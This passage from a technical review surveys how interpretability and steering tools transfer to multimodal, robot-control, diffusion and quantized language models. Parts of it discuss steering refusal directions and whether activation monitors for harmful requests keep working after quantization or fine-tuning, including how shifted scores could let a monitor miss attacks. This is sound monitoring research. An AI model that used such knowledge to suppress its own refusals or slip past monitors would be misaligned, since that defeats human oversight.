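With DINOv2, VISTA turned near-total failure into the best results, ahead of methods that steer the image encoder itself, which scored at most 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement. With CLIP, it slightly lowered both scores. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training, which rewards a good summary of the whole image and so blurs what each patch contains. This seems to conflict with the result from LLaVA 1.5, which also uses CLIP and relies heavily on an object's own patches, but the information a model needs may be at those patches even when the strongest text feature appears elsewhere. Localisation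 with CLIP also improved with larger language models.

VISTA is useful to developers who can retrain the adapter, but not to auditors who have to work with a finished model. It slightly lowered the smaller Gemma model's scores on most standard tests, but improved most of Llama's.

### Do text vectors help a model see?

Gan and colleagues also tried to improve perception with text vectors. They wrote sentences about spatial relations and counting, then computed each vector in a text-only model by subtracting the average activation of the other words from that of the key words, such as "left". They added the vector to the multimodal model built on that text-only model, choosing the layer and strength on questions outside the test. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the 150 test questions for each task.

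| Model | Task | No steering | Vector on image tokens | Vector on text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2, 3B | Spatial relations | 76.0 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| PaliGemma 2, 10B | Spatial relations | 79.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3, 8B | Spatial relations | 73.3 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| PaliGemma 2, 3B | Counting | 59.3 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| PaliGemma 2, 10B | Counting | 63.3 | 64.7 | 64.0 |
| Idefics3, 8B | Counting | 59.3 | 60.7 | 60.0 |

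Only the image-token column tests transfer to images. Its changes range from one fewer correct answer to five more, while a score of 76% on 150 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, or roughly five answers. The larger gains on spatial relations come from steering the words of the question, so they show only that text vectors still work after a language model has been trained further on images.

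The largest effect was on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, where steering raised Idefics3's counting accuracy from 59.8% to 94.0%. Gan and colleagues used the layer and strength from the earlier test, so the gain holds on new data. But they used a few CLEVR questions to choose whether to steer image tokens, text tokens or both, so the result doesn't show that the image tokens were responsible.

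None of these studies steers refusal or honesty, which matter more for safety than counting does. A researcher could apply the same steps by computing a refusal direction from written requests, showing the model the same requests as pictures of text and as photographs, and measuring refusals of both harmful and harmless images. Pictures of text should be the easier case, since Krojer and colleagues found that tokens covering printed words closely match those words when the encoder is CLIP. With DINOv2, which was trained without captions, the matches were generic words such as "screenshot".

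### Models trained on both from the start

In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared two native multimodal models, Chameleon and Emu3, with four models built on existing language models. In Chameleon, image and text activations are almost at right angles at every depth, with a median cosine similarity below 0.10. In Emu3, the similarity falls with depth from 0.2 to about zero, while in a newer LLaVA model it rises from 0.2 to 0.5. When they clustered the activations, every cluster in the native models contained either only image tokens or only text tokens, whereas clusters in LLaVA's later layers contained both.

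The native models also pass visual information to the text differently. In the smaller Chameleon, the end-of-image token receives 40–50% of the attention from text to the image part in layers 2 to 6. It also becomes the best place to read what the image shows, while the patches lose that information after about layer 10. Blocking attention to this token badly damaged image understanding, and editing it changed the model's output about the image. In LLaVA, the information stays spread over the patches. A probe or steering vector for Chameleon should therefore target the end-of-image token instead of the patches used for LLaVA.

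Two of the four comparison models, Janus and VILA-U, can also generate images but resemble LLaVA, so the ability to generate images does not explain the gap. Chameleon and Emu3 lack both a pretrained language model and an encoder trained to match images with text, and either absence could be the cause. Low cosine similarity between image and text tokens does not rule out transfer, because a constant shift between them would lower the similarity without changing the directions within each type.

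Difference-of-means vectors can be refitted to multimodal models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) computed the direction from text tokens to image tokens in Chameleon and found that intervening along it changed the model's accuracy on reasoning problems. For the 30-billion-parameter version, an earlier direction built from artificial token sequences gave inconclusive results, and rebuilding it from images inside full sequences resolved the question. This is method transfer. The direction captures the difference between text and image tokens, so the experiment does not test whether a concept learned from text works on images.

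There is less evidence for audio and video. Neo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues that found similar logit-lens patterns on images and audio. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that researchers have extended causal tracing to video models.

### What mixed data repairs

When image tokens lie in a different region from text, refitting the tool on both usually helps. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens, balanced between images and text, to find image-only features and features shared with text. Sometimes a simpler correction is enough. In late layers, the logit lens can decode image patches into little but commas and articles. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) removed a component common to text activations, and the same patches then decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". Serra and colleagues fine-tuned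 native multimodal models so that visual information reached the text through many tokens instead of one.

Tools that act on individual experts in a mixture-of-experts model may need separate fitting for images. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) found hundreds of experts in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B that process almost no text.

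Mixed data helps less with visual features that have no name. A text SAE can represent an image only through concepts it learned from text, and Kravets and colleagues note that a rare visual concept may activate a broader, less precise feature. An SAE trained on images can learn a separate direction for such a concept, but someone still has to work out what that direction represents. For example, a feature that responds to dogs might represent dogs, one breed or something dogs do.

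The damage that steering does to perception is only partly repaired. With VISTA and DINOv2, 96 of 100 removals succeeded, but in 49 of those the model also invented details. After a cat was removed from a couch, the model described a person in a white shirt sitting there. Replacement caused this less often (28 of 100), probably because it gives the model something definite to describe. With CLIP, steering every image token to turn a cat into a dog led the model to describe a person in a blue jacket by a fence. A test that checks only whether the target word disappeared would count such answers as successes.

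### Steering a robot

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Many are vision-language models trained further on recorded robot motion. OpenVLA and π0-FAST, for example, represent movements with rarely used vocabulary tokens.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for verbal concepts that survive robot training. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Decoding $w_i$ with the model's vocabulary gives a list of words for the neuron and requires no robot data. These lists were about as meaningful after robot training as before, although the trained model outputs only movements. To steer the model, the researchers picked 10 or 20 neurons whose lists contained words like "fast"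 and set their activations to a constant.

In simulation, "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's gripper move 27.73% further on average than "slow" neurons did, over ten tasks. The effect ranged from almost nothing to large, depending on the settings. Comparing "fast" with "slow" can't show whether both work. In tests with a real arm, π0-FAST didn't lift a toy as high with "low" neurons and predicted smaller steps with "slow" ones, but "high" and "fast" neurons gave results similar to no steering. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model's normal movement may already count as high and fast. They had also fine-tuned it on recordings that varied in height and speed. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, and the steered ones were just predicted.

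Khan and colleagues showed a more direct transfer by steering a simulated gripper with an SAE trained on text. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, mention that result and give reasons for caution about what action features mean. They recorded activations while the robot model π0.5 did one task, then inserted them while it faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of cases, its movements followed the recorded task, even though the objects were elsewhere. On a real arm, they moved the object from the recorded task 10–15 cm, and the arm still repeated the recorded motion in all 50 trials, closing on air or on the wrong block.

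An activation that seems to represent "pick up the soup" may instead encode a path to where the soup used to be. The two meanings are hard to tell apart in ordinary data because objects in training recordings tend to stay in the same places.

SAEs also need different checks in vision-language-action models. Grant and colleagues trained one on π0.5's activations averaged over 50 action tokens, and it explained more than 95% of the variance. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object and gripping it. Keeping the tokens separate avoided this drop in π0.5. In the original OpenVLA, even small reconstruction errors cause the model to select the wrong movement code, and inserting an SAE anywhere but the last layer reduced success to zero.

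## Diffusion models for images and text

Most of the models covered so far write text from left to right without changing earlier words. A diffusion model starts with an output that is all noise, or all blanks, and improves all of it over many steps. Many image generators and some recent language models work this way. A growing number of diffusion models use transformers, and researchers have adapted probes, SAEs and steering vectors to them with modest changes. The generation procedure causes more of the difficulty than the network does, because the same layers run at every step on a different mixture of noise and content.

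### Generating by repeated denoising

Developers train an image diffusion model on pictures to which they have added random noise. In a common formulation,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the timestep $t$ rises. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and a text prompt, and predicts the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step. Fast models need one to four steps, and others need 20 or more.

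Image diffusion models commonly use either a U-Net or a diffusion transformer. A U-Net shrinks the image through a series of layers to a small bottleneck, then enlarges it again. A diffusion transformer treats patches of the image as tokens, as a vision transformer does. *SHIFT* (2026) describes the field's move from U-Nets to diffusion transformers. In FLUX, a widely studied diffusion transformer, some blocks keep text and image tokens in separate residual streams that interact only through attention, so a researcher has to choose which stream to steer.

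The layers of many diffusion transformers also depend on the timestep. *DifFRACT* (2026) gives the feed-forward update in FLUX, which in simplified form is

$$x \leftarrow x + g_{t,c} \odot \text{MLP}\big(\text{norm}_{t,c}(x)\big).$$

The gate $g$ and the rescaling inside the norm both depend on the timestep $t$ and a summary $c$ of the prompt. The same block therefore computes a somewhat different function at each step. *DifFRACT* traces circuits in FLUX by holding these values constant, so each circuit describes a single step.

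Masked diffusion language models use masks instead of noise. During training, a mask token replaces a random share of the words, and the network predicts the originals. To write an answer, the model starts with only masks and predicts every position at once. A sampler then keeps the most confident predictions, masks the rest again and repeats the process. LLaDA-8B was trained this way from scratch, while Dream-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model. According to *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025), LLaDA's network resembles a standard transformer, except that each token can attend to words on both sides. Unlike a looped transformer, which repeats its layers before it predicts anything, a diffusion model makes a complete draft at every step and feeds part of it back in.

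### What changes for the tools

Interpretability and steering tools for diffusion models must account for the denoising step as well as the layer and token position. For a 60-token answer, an ordinary 32-layer language model produces $32 \times 60 = 1{,}920$ residual-stream vectors. LLaDA, a diffusion language model that also has 32 layers, produces 122,880 over 64 denoising steps. A probe fitted on nearly finished text may not work on text that is mostly blank.

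Diffusion models also have no single next token to measure. Barez and colleagues point out that many interpretability studies use the predicted next token, such as "yes" or "no", as a sign of the model's behaviour. In a diffusion language model, a researcher has to pick a token position and a denoising step, or score the finished text. Image diffusion models have no vocabulary to decode into, so researchers usually judge the finished picture with another model.

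Finally, a text diffusion model revises many positions together. A patch at one position can affect words on both sides within the same step. It can also change which predictions the sampler keeps, which changes the context for every later step. A researcher could separate these effects by repeating the test while holding fixed the original order in which the sampler kept predictions. A Jacobian lens should work within one step, but derivatives can't pass through the sampler's discrete choice of tokens. Image denoising has no such discrete choice, so derivatives could in principle be computed through all the steps.

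### A logit lens on a masked sentence

Suppose a model fills the blanks in "She moved to ▢ ▢ last year" with Los Angeles with probability 0.4, New York with 0.3 and New Orleans with 0.2, with other places sharing the rest. The table shows what a lens at the final layer would give in a left-to-right model and in a masked diffusion model with these probabilities.

| Model and moment | First blank | Second blank |
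|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, after "She moved to" | New 0.5, Los 0.4 | No reading yet |
| Left-to-right, after "She moved to New" | New (written) | York 0.6, Orleans 0.4 |
| Masked diffusion, step 1 | New 0.5, Los 0.4 | Angeles 0.4, York 0.3 |
| Masked diffusion, step 2 | New (kept) | York 0.6, Orleans 0.4 |

At step 1, the most likely first word is "New" and the most likely second word is "Angeles", although "New Angeles" is not among the model's candidates. This happens because the prediction for each blank does not yet depend on the word chosen for the other. Once the sampler keeps "New", the most likely second word changes to "York". Someone looking for a hidden plan in a masked model should therefore not join readings from different blanks into a phrase. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that even in ordinary models, a later layer can overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10. In a diffusion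 model, a later step can also overwrite it.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) applied the lens at every layer and step of four diffusion language models and measured how often its top word matched the word in the finished text. At the last layer of MDLM, a 124-million-parameter model, the match rate rose from 3.6% at the first step to 60.1% halfway through and 86.9% at the end. These rates include positions where the word is already visible, which makes many of the matches easy. At masked positions alone, the rate reached 53.1%. Words became readable abruptly around layer 26 in LLaDA and layer 22 in Dream.

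The 86.9% came from a lens that used MDLM's whole output stage, which adjusts to the noise level. A plain lens, which only multiplied by the unembedding, gave at most about 8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the states are unreadable without the noise level, but the two lenses also differ in whether they apply the rest of the output stage. Giving the full stage the wrong noise level would be a better test of that conclusion. The plain lens reached 72% in SEDD, which has the same basic design as MDLM but a different training objective, and at least 93% in Dream and LLaDA, which have no noise-level input.

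Networks without that input can still estimate the noise level. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small masked diffusion models and fitted a linear probe for the share of masked tokens in the text. The probe explained none of the variance at the input, but 82–91% from a single position after the first attention layer. They then copied the activation's component along the probe's direction from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one. This made the model's predictions less certain, closing 40% of the gap in certainty between the two texts on average, while a random direction had little effect.

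The patching test matters because a probe alone could mislead here. In *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026), a linear probe recovered the timestep from an image model that had no timestep input, but much of the timestep information was also recoverable from early layers of an untrained network.

### Editing images while the model draws them

In 2022, Mingi Kwon and colleagues showed that shifting activations in a U-Net's bottleneck, where the image representation has the lowest resolution, could edit a picture, for example by adding a smile. Similar shifts worked on different images, so the method is close to using a steering vector. Researchers still use the bottleneck; *CASL* (2026), for example, trains an SAE on bottleneck activations from one fixed timestep.

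Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a U-Net model that can generate an image in one step. They chose the four of its 11 transformer blocks that most affected the image and trained the SAEs on what each block adds to the residual stream. The SAEs still reconstructed activations well when Turbo used four steps, and even in the original SDXL with 20 steps. This is artefact transfer across denoising steps and between two models, though the two are closely related because Turbo was made from SDXL.

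To measure the effects of interventions, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They moved features from one picture's run into the other's, then measured how well the result matched the new prompt and how much else had changed. Across nine types of edit, SAE features gave finer control than neurons or whole activations. One block worked best for adding, removing or changing objects, and another for colour, background and style. The test used 296 hand-checked pairs in which both pictures and the outlines of the objects were correct, so it gives little evidence about edits to pictures that the model generates badly.

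A common sampling method can nearly cancel such an edit. In classifier-free guidance, the model makes one prediction $c$ with the prompt and another $u$ without it, then combines them as

$$u + s\,(c - u).$$

Suppose a feature shifts a prediction by $\delta$, and the guidance strength $s$ is 5. Adding the feature to both runs shifts the result by only $\delta$, because the shift cancels in the difference between the runs. Adding it to the first run and subtracting it from the second shifts the result by $-\delta + 5 \cdot 2\delta = 9\delta$, if we ignore nonlinear effects. Surkov and colleagues had to use the second approach in SDXL. A researcher who tried only the first approach could wrongly conclude that SDXL does not use the feature.

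A feature's effect also depends on when during generation the researcher intervenes. Tinaz and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* that early interventions can change a picture's composition, middle ones mainly its style, and late ones only fine texture. Surkov and colleagues found that the set of active features soon stops changing much. These findings can both be true if a feature stays active after the part of the picture it controls has become fixed.

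Researchers disagree about how an SAE should handle denoising timesteps. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) compares several approaches. Tinaz and colleagues train a separate SAE for each block and timestep, which would mean 80 SAEs for four blocks and 20 steps. Surkov and colleagues train one SAE per block and reuse it across timesteps. The paper's own method learns from whole denoising runs, so each feature has a time course. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single SAE for all of a U-Net's attention blocks and timesteps, and its features can be used to erase objects, nudity or styles.

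Researchers have also extended SAEs from U-Nets to diffusion transformers. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX's residual stream. The SAEs reconstructed it accurately, were easier to interpret than the model's neurons, and could be used to steer image generation. A fixed direction may not be the best way to steer, and *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a learned curve instead. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for image models, describes the available methods as fragmented and tied to particular architectures, so part of the obstacle to transfer is a lack of shared software.

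### SAEs in diffusion language models

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the diffusion models Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B and, for comparison, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, using almost the same recipe for all four. For the diffusion models, they masked a random share of each text and trained one SAE on the masked positions and another on the visible ones. Inserting an SAE's reconstruction usually makes a model's predictions worse, but in Dream's early layers it sometimes made them slightly better, for reasons that remain unclear. SAEs trained on the base models also transferred to versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

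They then steered with one feature at a time, adding its direction at each of 30 denoising steps. Dream and Qwen are closely comparable because they have the same size and layout. In the table, concept gain is how much more the text expressed the feature's concept, and the overall score is concept gain plus 0.3 times the relative drop in perplexity. The Dream columns use the SAE trained on masked positions.

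| Layer (0–27) | Qwen, concept gain | Dream, concept gain | Qwen, overall | Dream, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.29 |

Wang and colleagues report that steering scores in deep layers are typically 2 to 10 times as high in diffusion models. That figure depends partly on the last layer, where steering Qwen hardly works. At each model's best layer, the concept gain is 0.35 in Dream and 0.28 in Qwen, so steering works at least as well in Dream, but the advantage is modest. The perplexity term can also mislead, because Zhou and colleagues found that strong steering made LLaDA repeat itself, which lowers perplexity while making the text worse.

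Probes carried over easily. With half the words masked, Zhou and colleagues' probes distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 98% accuracy in both Dream and LLaDA. Their SAE features were less stable as the amount of masking changed. One sentiment feature in MDLM barely separated the two kinds of review when the text was nearly complete (effect size 0.007), but separated them much better when nearly everything was masked (0.170). Someone who labelled features using only finished text would miss this one.

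The best layers for probing and steering can also differ. In MDLM, sentiment probes worked best at layer 8, but steering worked better at layers 5–7 than at any later group. In SEDD, steering was far more effective at layers 8–10 than at layers 5–7. The two models have the same architecture and training data but different training objectives, so a rule about which layer to steer can fail even when the architecture stays the same.

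### When to steer

Zhou and colleagues tracked when the features for topic, sentiment and style became active during generation. In MDLM, topic features reached half their final change after 2% of the steps, and sentiment features after 23%. In LLaDA, 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the steps. In Dream, all of this growth came in the last quarter, perhaps because Dream began as a left-to-right model.

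If steering helps more at some steps than at others, spreading it evenly wastes effort. Let $s_t$ be the benefit per unit of steering at step $t$, and let the damage be $\frac12 c_t \alpha_t^2$ for a strength $\alpha_t$. For a given total benefit, damage is lowest when

$$\alpha_t \propto s_t / c_t.$$

Suppose four steps have benefits of 3, 1, 0 and 0 per unit of steering strength, and each has a damage coefficient of 1. Steering every step at strength 1 gives a total benefit of 4 and total damage of 2. Strengths of 1.2, 0.4, 0 and 0 give the same benefit with damage of 0.8.

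In practice neither quantity is known, so Zhou and colleagues set the strength according to how fast the relevant features were growing. The table shows average results for steering one property at a time. The first number is a classifier's confidence (in per cent) that the text has the desired property, and the second is fluency on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | No steering | SAE features, every step | SAE features, timed | Difference-of-means vector |
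|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, 124M | 34.2 / 2.32 | 89.5 / 2.06 | 89.1 / 2.15 | 69.9 / 1.34 |
| SEDD, 124M | 33.4 / 2.23 | 97.7 / 2.00 | 89.1 / 2.17 | 97.1 / 2.12 |
| LLaDA, 8B | 35.1 / 3.56 | 95.0 / 2.56 | 84.8 / 2.97 | 52.8 / 3.41 |
| Dream, 7B | 30.8 / 3.75 | 99.5 / 2.05 | 98.8 / 2.21 | 95.5 / 2.96 |

Timed steering produced more fluent text in all four models, but it reduced control by about 10 points in LLaDA and 9 in SEDD. Zhou and colleagues found that timing gave better quality in 82% of comparisons at equal control, but better control in only 47% of comparisons at equal quality. In Dream, a simple difference-of-means vector kept the text much more fluent than SAE steering and lost little control.

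The Dream result also shows that late steering can work, since control barely fell when the timed method left the first three-quarters of the steps unsteered. By contrast, *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) found that a single direction could control refusals in LLaDA and related models, with most of the effect coming from early steps and mid-to-late layers. Steering early is therefore a reasonable starting point for LLaDA but not a rule for all masked diffusion models. That a single direction worked in LLaDA also suggests that the weak difference-of-means result in the table is due more to the property being steered or the settings than to the architecture.

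Shnaidman and colleagues found that their direction did not reliably work in Llama 3 8B, and they attribute this to the difference in architecture. But artefacts transferred without adjustment fail even between two training runs of the same dense transformer. Testing whether architecture caused the failure would require first fitting a map between the two models.

Another approach recomputes the steering vector during generation. *ILRR* (2026) starts from a reference text with the desired property. At each step, it masks this text as heavily as the current draft, runs both through the model, and moves the draft's activations towards the reference's. This keeps both sets of activations at the same noise level, but each steered step requires a second pass through the network.

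### What happens to known circuits

Catruna and Radoi trained small left-to-right models and masked diffusion models with matching designs. Both kinds learned an induction circuit, but only with at least two layers. The masked models learned a two-sided version, in which one first-layer head copies information from the word to the left of the blank and another copies it from the word to the right. Heads in the second layer then attend to a place with the same neighbours and copy the word there. This circuit worked about equally well whether the match came earlier or later in the text.

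The masked model gained less from repetition than the left-to-right model when given only the left context (2.23 against 3.46 nats of log-probability), but more when given both sides (4.39 nats). The basic algorithm therefore transfers, but looking only for heads that attend to the previous token would reveal only half the circuit. These models had at most three layers and no feed-forward blocks, and the texts were random tokens.

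In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied larger models that began as left-to-right transformers. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and Llama 2 7B with its diffusion version, DiffuLLaMA. For each task, they took only the examples that both models in a pair solved and used gradients to pick the 1,000 most important connections in each model. The table converts their overlap scores into approximate numbers of shared connections.

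| Task | Shared, Qwen and Dream | Shared, Llama and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, Qwen → Dream | Average layer, Llama → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | 320 | 160 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Pick a later year | 450 | 100 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Fill a gap in a text | 370 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |
| Combine numbers to reach a target | 16 | 62 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |

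Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training preserves circuits for tasks that depend on earlier text and reorganises those for tasks that depend on the whole sequence. The shift to earlier layers is largest for the last two tasks in both pairs, which supports this. The overlap in connections fits less well, because Dream kept more of Qwen's connections for filling gaps than for naming the recipient. The training data changed along with the objective, so either could have contributed.

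These changes are in the network's weights, not in the sampler. Dream has the same layout as Qwen and was initialized from its weights, but a circuit map of Qwen would be a poor guide to how Dream solves the number task. The changes are a smaller obstacle for probes, SAEs and steering vectors, because refitting them does not depend on the old circuits remaining intact.

### Steering through the sampler

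The generation procedure also offers a control that left-to-right models lack. Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, steer by choosing which predictions become permanent. They delete each predicted word from the current draft in turn and measure how much a score for the desired property falls. They then rank the words by

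$$r_i = \lambda q_i + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the model's confidence in word $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the fall in the score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.75$, a word with a confidence of 0.8 and the largest contribution (1.0) scores 0.85. It would beat a word with a confidence of 0.9 and a contribution of 0.2, which scores 0.725.

In LLaDA and its vision-language version, giving more weight to the desired property raised its score in every setting tested, but also raised perplexity. The method worked with and without activation steering. It can also work for goals with no single steering direction, such as making a summary follow from its source. But it needs an outside scorer and many evaluations. If the sampler keeps one word per step, a 60-word answer requires scoring $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ shortened drafts.

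When Aigueperse and colleagues moved from LLaDA to Dream, they kept the same settings for choosing words but had to select new layers and strengths for the steering vectors.

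## Quantized, pruned and distilled versions of a model

A tool can fail even when the architecture stays the same, because companies often serve a cheaper version of the model that researchers studied. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Pruning deletes weights, or whole experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Probes and steering vectors fitted on a full model usually keep working after mild quantization, but SAE features are more fragile, and pruning does more damage than mild quantization. A student is a new network, so tools built for the teacher generally need to be refitted or mapped to it.

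Quantizing a 70-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from 140 gigabytes to 35. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) reports serving quantized models 1.7 to 3.7 times as fast as the originals. For some models, an average of 3.3 bits per weight was enough to preserve benchmark scores. Keeping the next-token probabilities almost unchanged took 5 to 6 bits, so a quantized model can match the original on benchmarks while producing noticeably different probabilities.

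### How far rounding moves a probe's score

The simplest quantizers round each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. If the step between them is $\Delta$, the rounding error has a variance of about $\Delta^2/12$. Each bit removed roughly doubles the step.

Suppose these errors change an activation $h$ by an error $e$ that is 5% as long as $h$ and equally likely to point in any direction. With $d = 4096$ dimensions, its typical size along one direction $u$ of length 1 is

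$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot e)^2\big]} = \frac{\lVert e \rVert}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{0.05\,\lVert h \rVert}{64} \approx 0.0008\,\lVert h \rVert.$$

If activations for harmful prompts typically lie 5% of their length from a probe's boundary, rounding moves them only 1/64 of the way to it. An error as long as the rounding error but pointing straight at the boundary would move them all the way there.

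This protects strong signals more than weak ones. If a concept's component is only as large as a random direction's, it is also about $\lVert h \rVert/64$, and the error is again 5% of it.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measures real rounding noise in activations. Khatri left the weights unquantized and varied the number format and the batch size, which is how many prompts the hardware processes together. Changing the batch size in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, moved activations by about 1%. The noise tended to be largest in the directions where activations vary most, but only 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts changed.

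A modified version of the calculation explains why. If the error along every direction is 5% of the data's usual spread there, a probe's score moves by about 5% of its own spread, and only prompts very near the boundary are classified differently. Khatri's tasks were classifying film reviews and detecting spam, where probes separate the classes well. The same error would probably change more classifications for a deception probe with more borderline cases.

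### When the noise is too large or too uneven

Outlier dimensions cause large rounding errors when a quantizer rounds activations as well as weights. If the largest magnitude in a vector is 100 and one 8-bit scale covers the whole vector, the step is $100/127 \approx 0.79$, so every entry with magnitude below 0.39 becomes zero. Practical methods avoid this by treating the outlier dimensions separately or rescaling them first.

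Whole tokens can be outliers too. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) measured the lengths of tokens' activation vectors at one layer of Granite-3.1-2B and found a median of 4,146 for the first token and 14.4 for the others. A 5% error in the first token alone would add an error of 2.1 to an average over 100 tokens, or about 14% of a normal token's length.

Quantization noise becomes too large at very low bit widths. With simple rounding, the step between adjacent values is about 18 times as large at 4 bits as at 8 bits.

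Rounding can also flip a choice between nearly tied options, such as which expert runs in a mixture-of-experts model, and the layer's output then changes abruptly. The tests below mostly used dense models, so they provide little evidence about flipped experts. Khatri measured flips in the next token. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, and by token 20 the two runs were on different tokens in 25% of cases. Across all the settings tested, 12.9% of probe classifications at token 20 changed where the generated text had diverged, compared with 0.15% where it had not.

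### Probes and steering vectors on quantized models

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the largest test of frozen probes. Duan trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and refusal on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then ran them unchanged on modified versions of the same models. NF4 is a 4-bit format designed for bell-shaped weight distributions. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to limit the damage from rounding. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small add-on matrices called adapters.

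| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost 0.05 or more | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or NF4 weights | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ (Qwen only) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations (Qwen only) | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on an NF4 model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

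Quantization did far less harm than fine-tuning. Duan concludes that combining the two is especially damaging, but the last row covers only a safety adapter and the row above it averages three kinds of adapter, so the choice of adapter could explain some of the gap between the rows.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that refusal fine-tuning made probes stale, but quantization alone did not. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits reduced the separation between harmful and other content only from 5.67 to 5.42 standard deviations, according to *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026).

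AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, but a deployed monitor usually has a fixed threshold. If quantization lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change but the monitor would miss more attacks. Duan's table is therefore strong evidence that the probes' directions still work after quantization, but weaker evidence that their alarm rates stay the same.

Steering directions also change little when a model is quantized. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) computed separate steering vectors for sentiment and reasoning length at each precision in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Cosine similarity with the 16-bit vectors was 0.989–0.998 for the 8-bit vectors and 0.945–0.990 for the NF4 vectors. The strength needed for a given change in sentiment was 0.74 to 1.12 times the original, so the strength may need retuning even if the direction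 does not.

They refitted every vector, so this tests method transfer. Makarov tested artefact transfer by fitting tools that reduce toxic language on two full-precision models, each with about 2 billion parameters, and applying them unchanged to NF4 versions. The tools were a difference-of-means vector and three maps that can push different tokens in different directions. For the vector and two of the maps, refitting on the NF4 model did not reduce toxicity significantly compared with reusing the tool unchanged. Refitting could still have a small benefit, because the confidence intervals include extra toxicity from reuse of up to 14% of the toxicity that remains with the difference-of-means vector. The third map was unstable, and refitting it often made it worse.

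Quantization can also change the behaviour that a steering test uses as its baseline. Bhandari and Wade found that quantizing Mistral-7B to NF4 reduced its accuracy on school maths problems from 54.5% to 36.5%, without any steering. Someone who compared the steered NF4 model with the original would wrongly blame the steering vector for that loss.

### SAE features blur sooner

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) ran existing SAEs on models with rounded weights. A feature "survived" if its activations correlated above 0.9 with those from the original model on the same tokens. The weight error in the table is relative to the average size of a weight.

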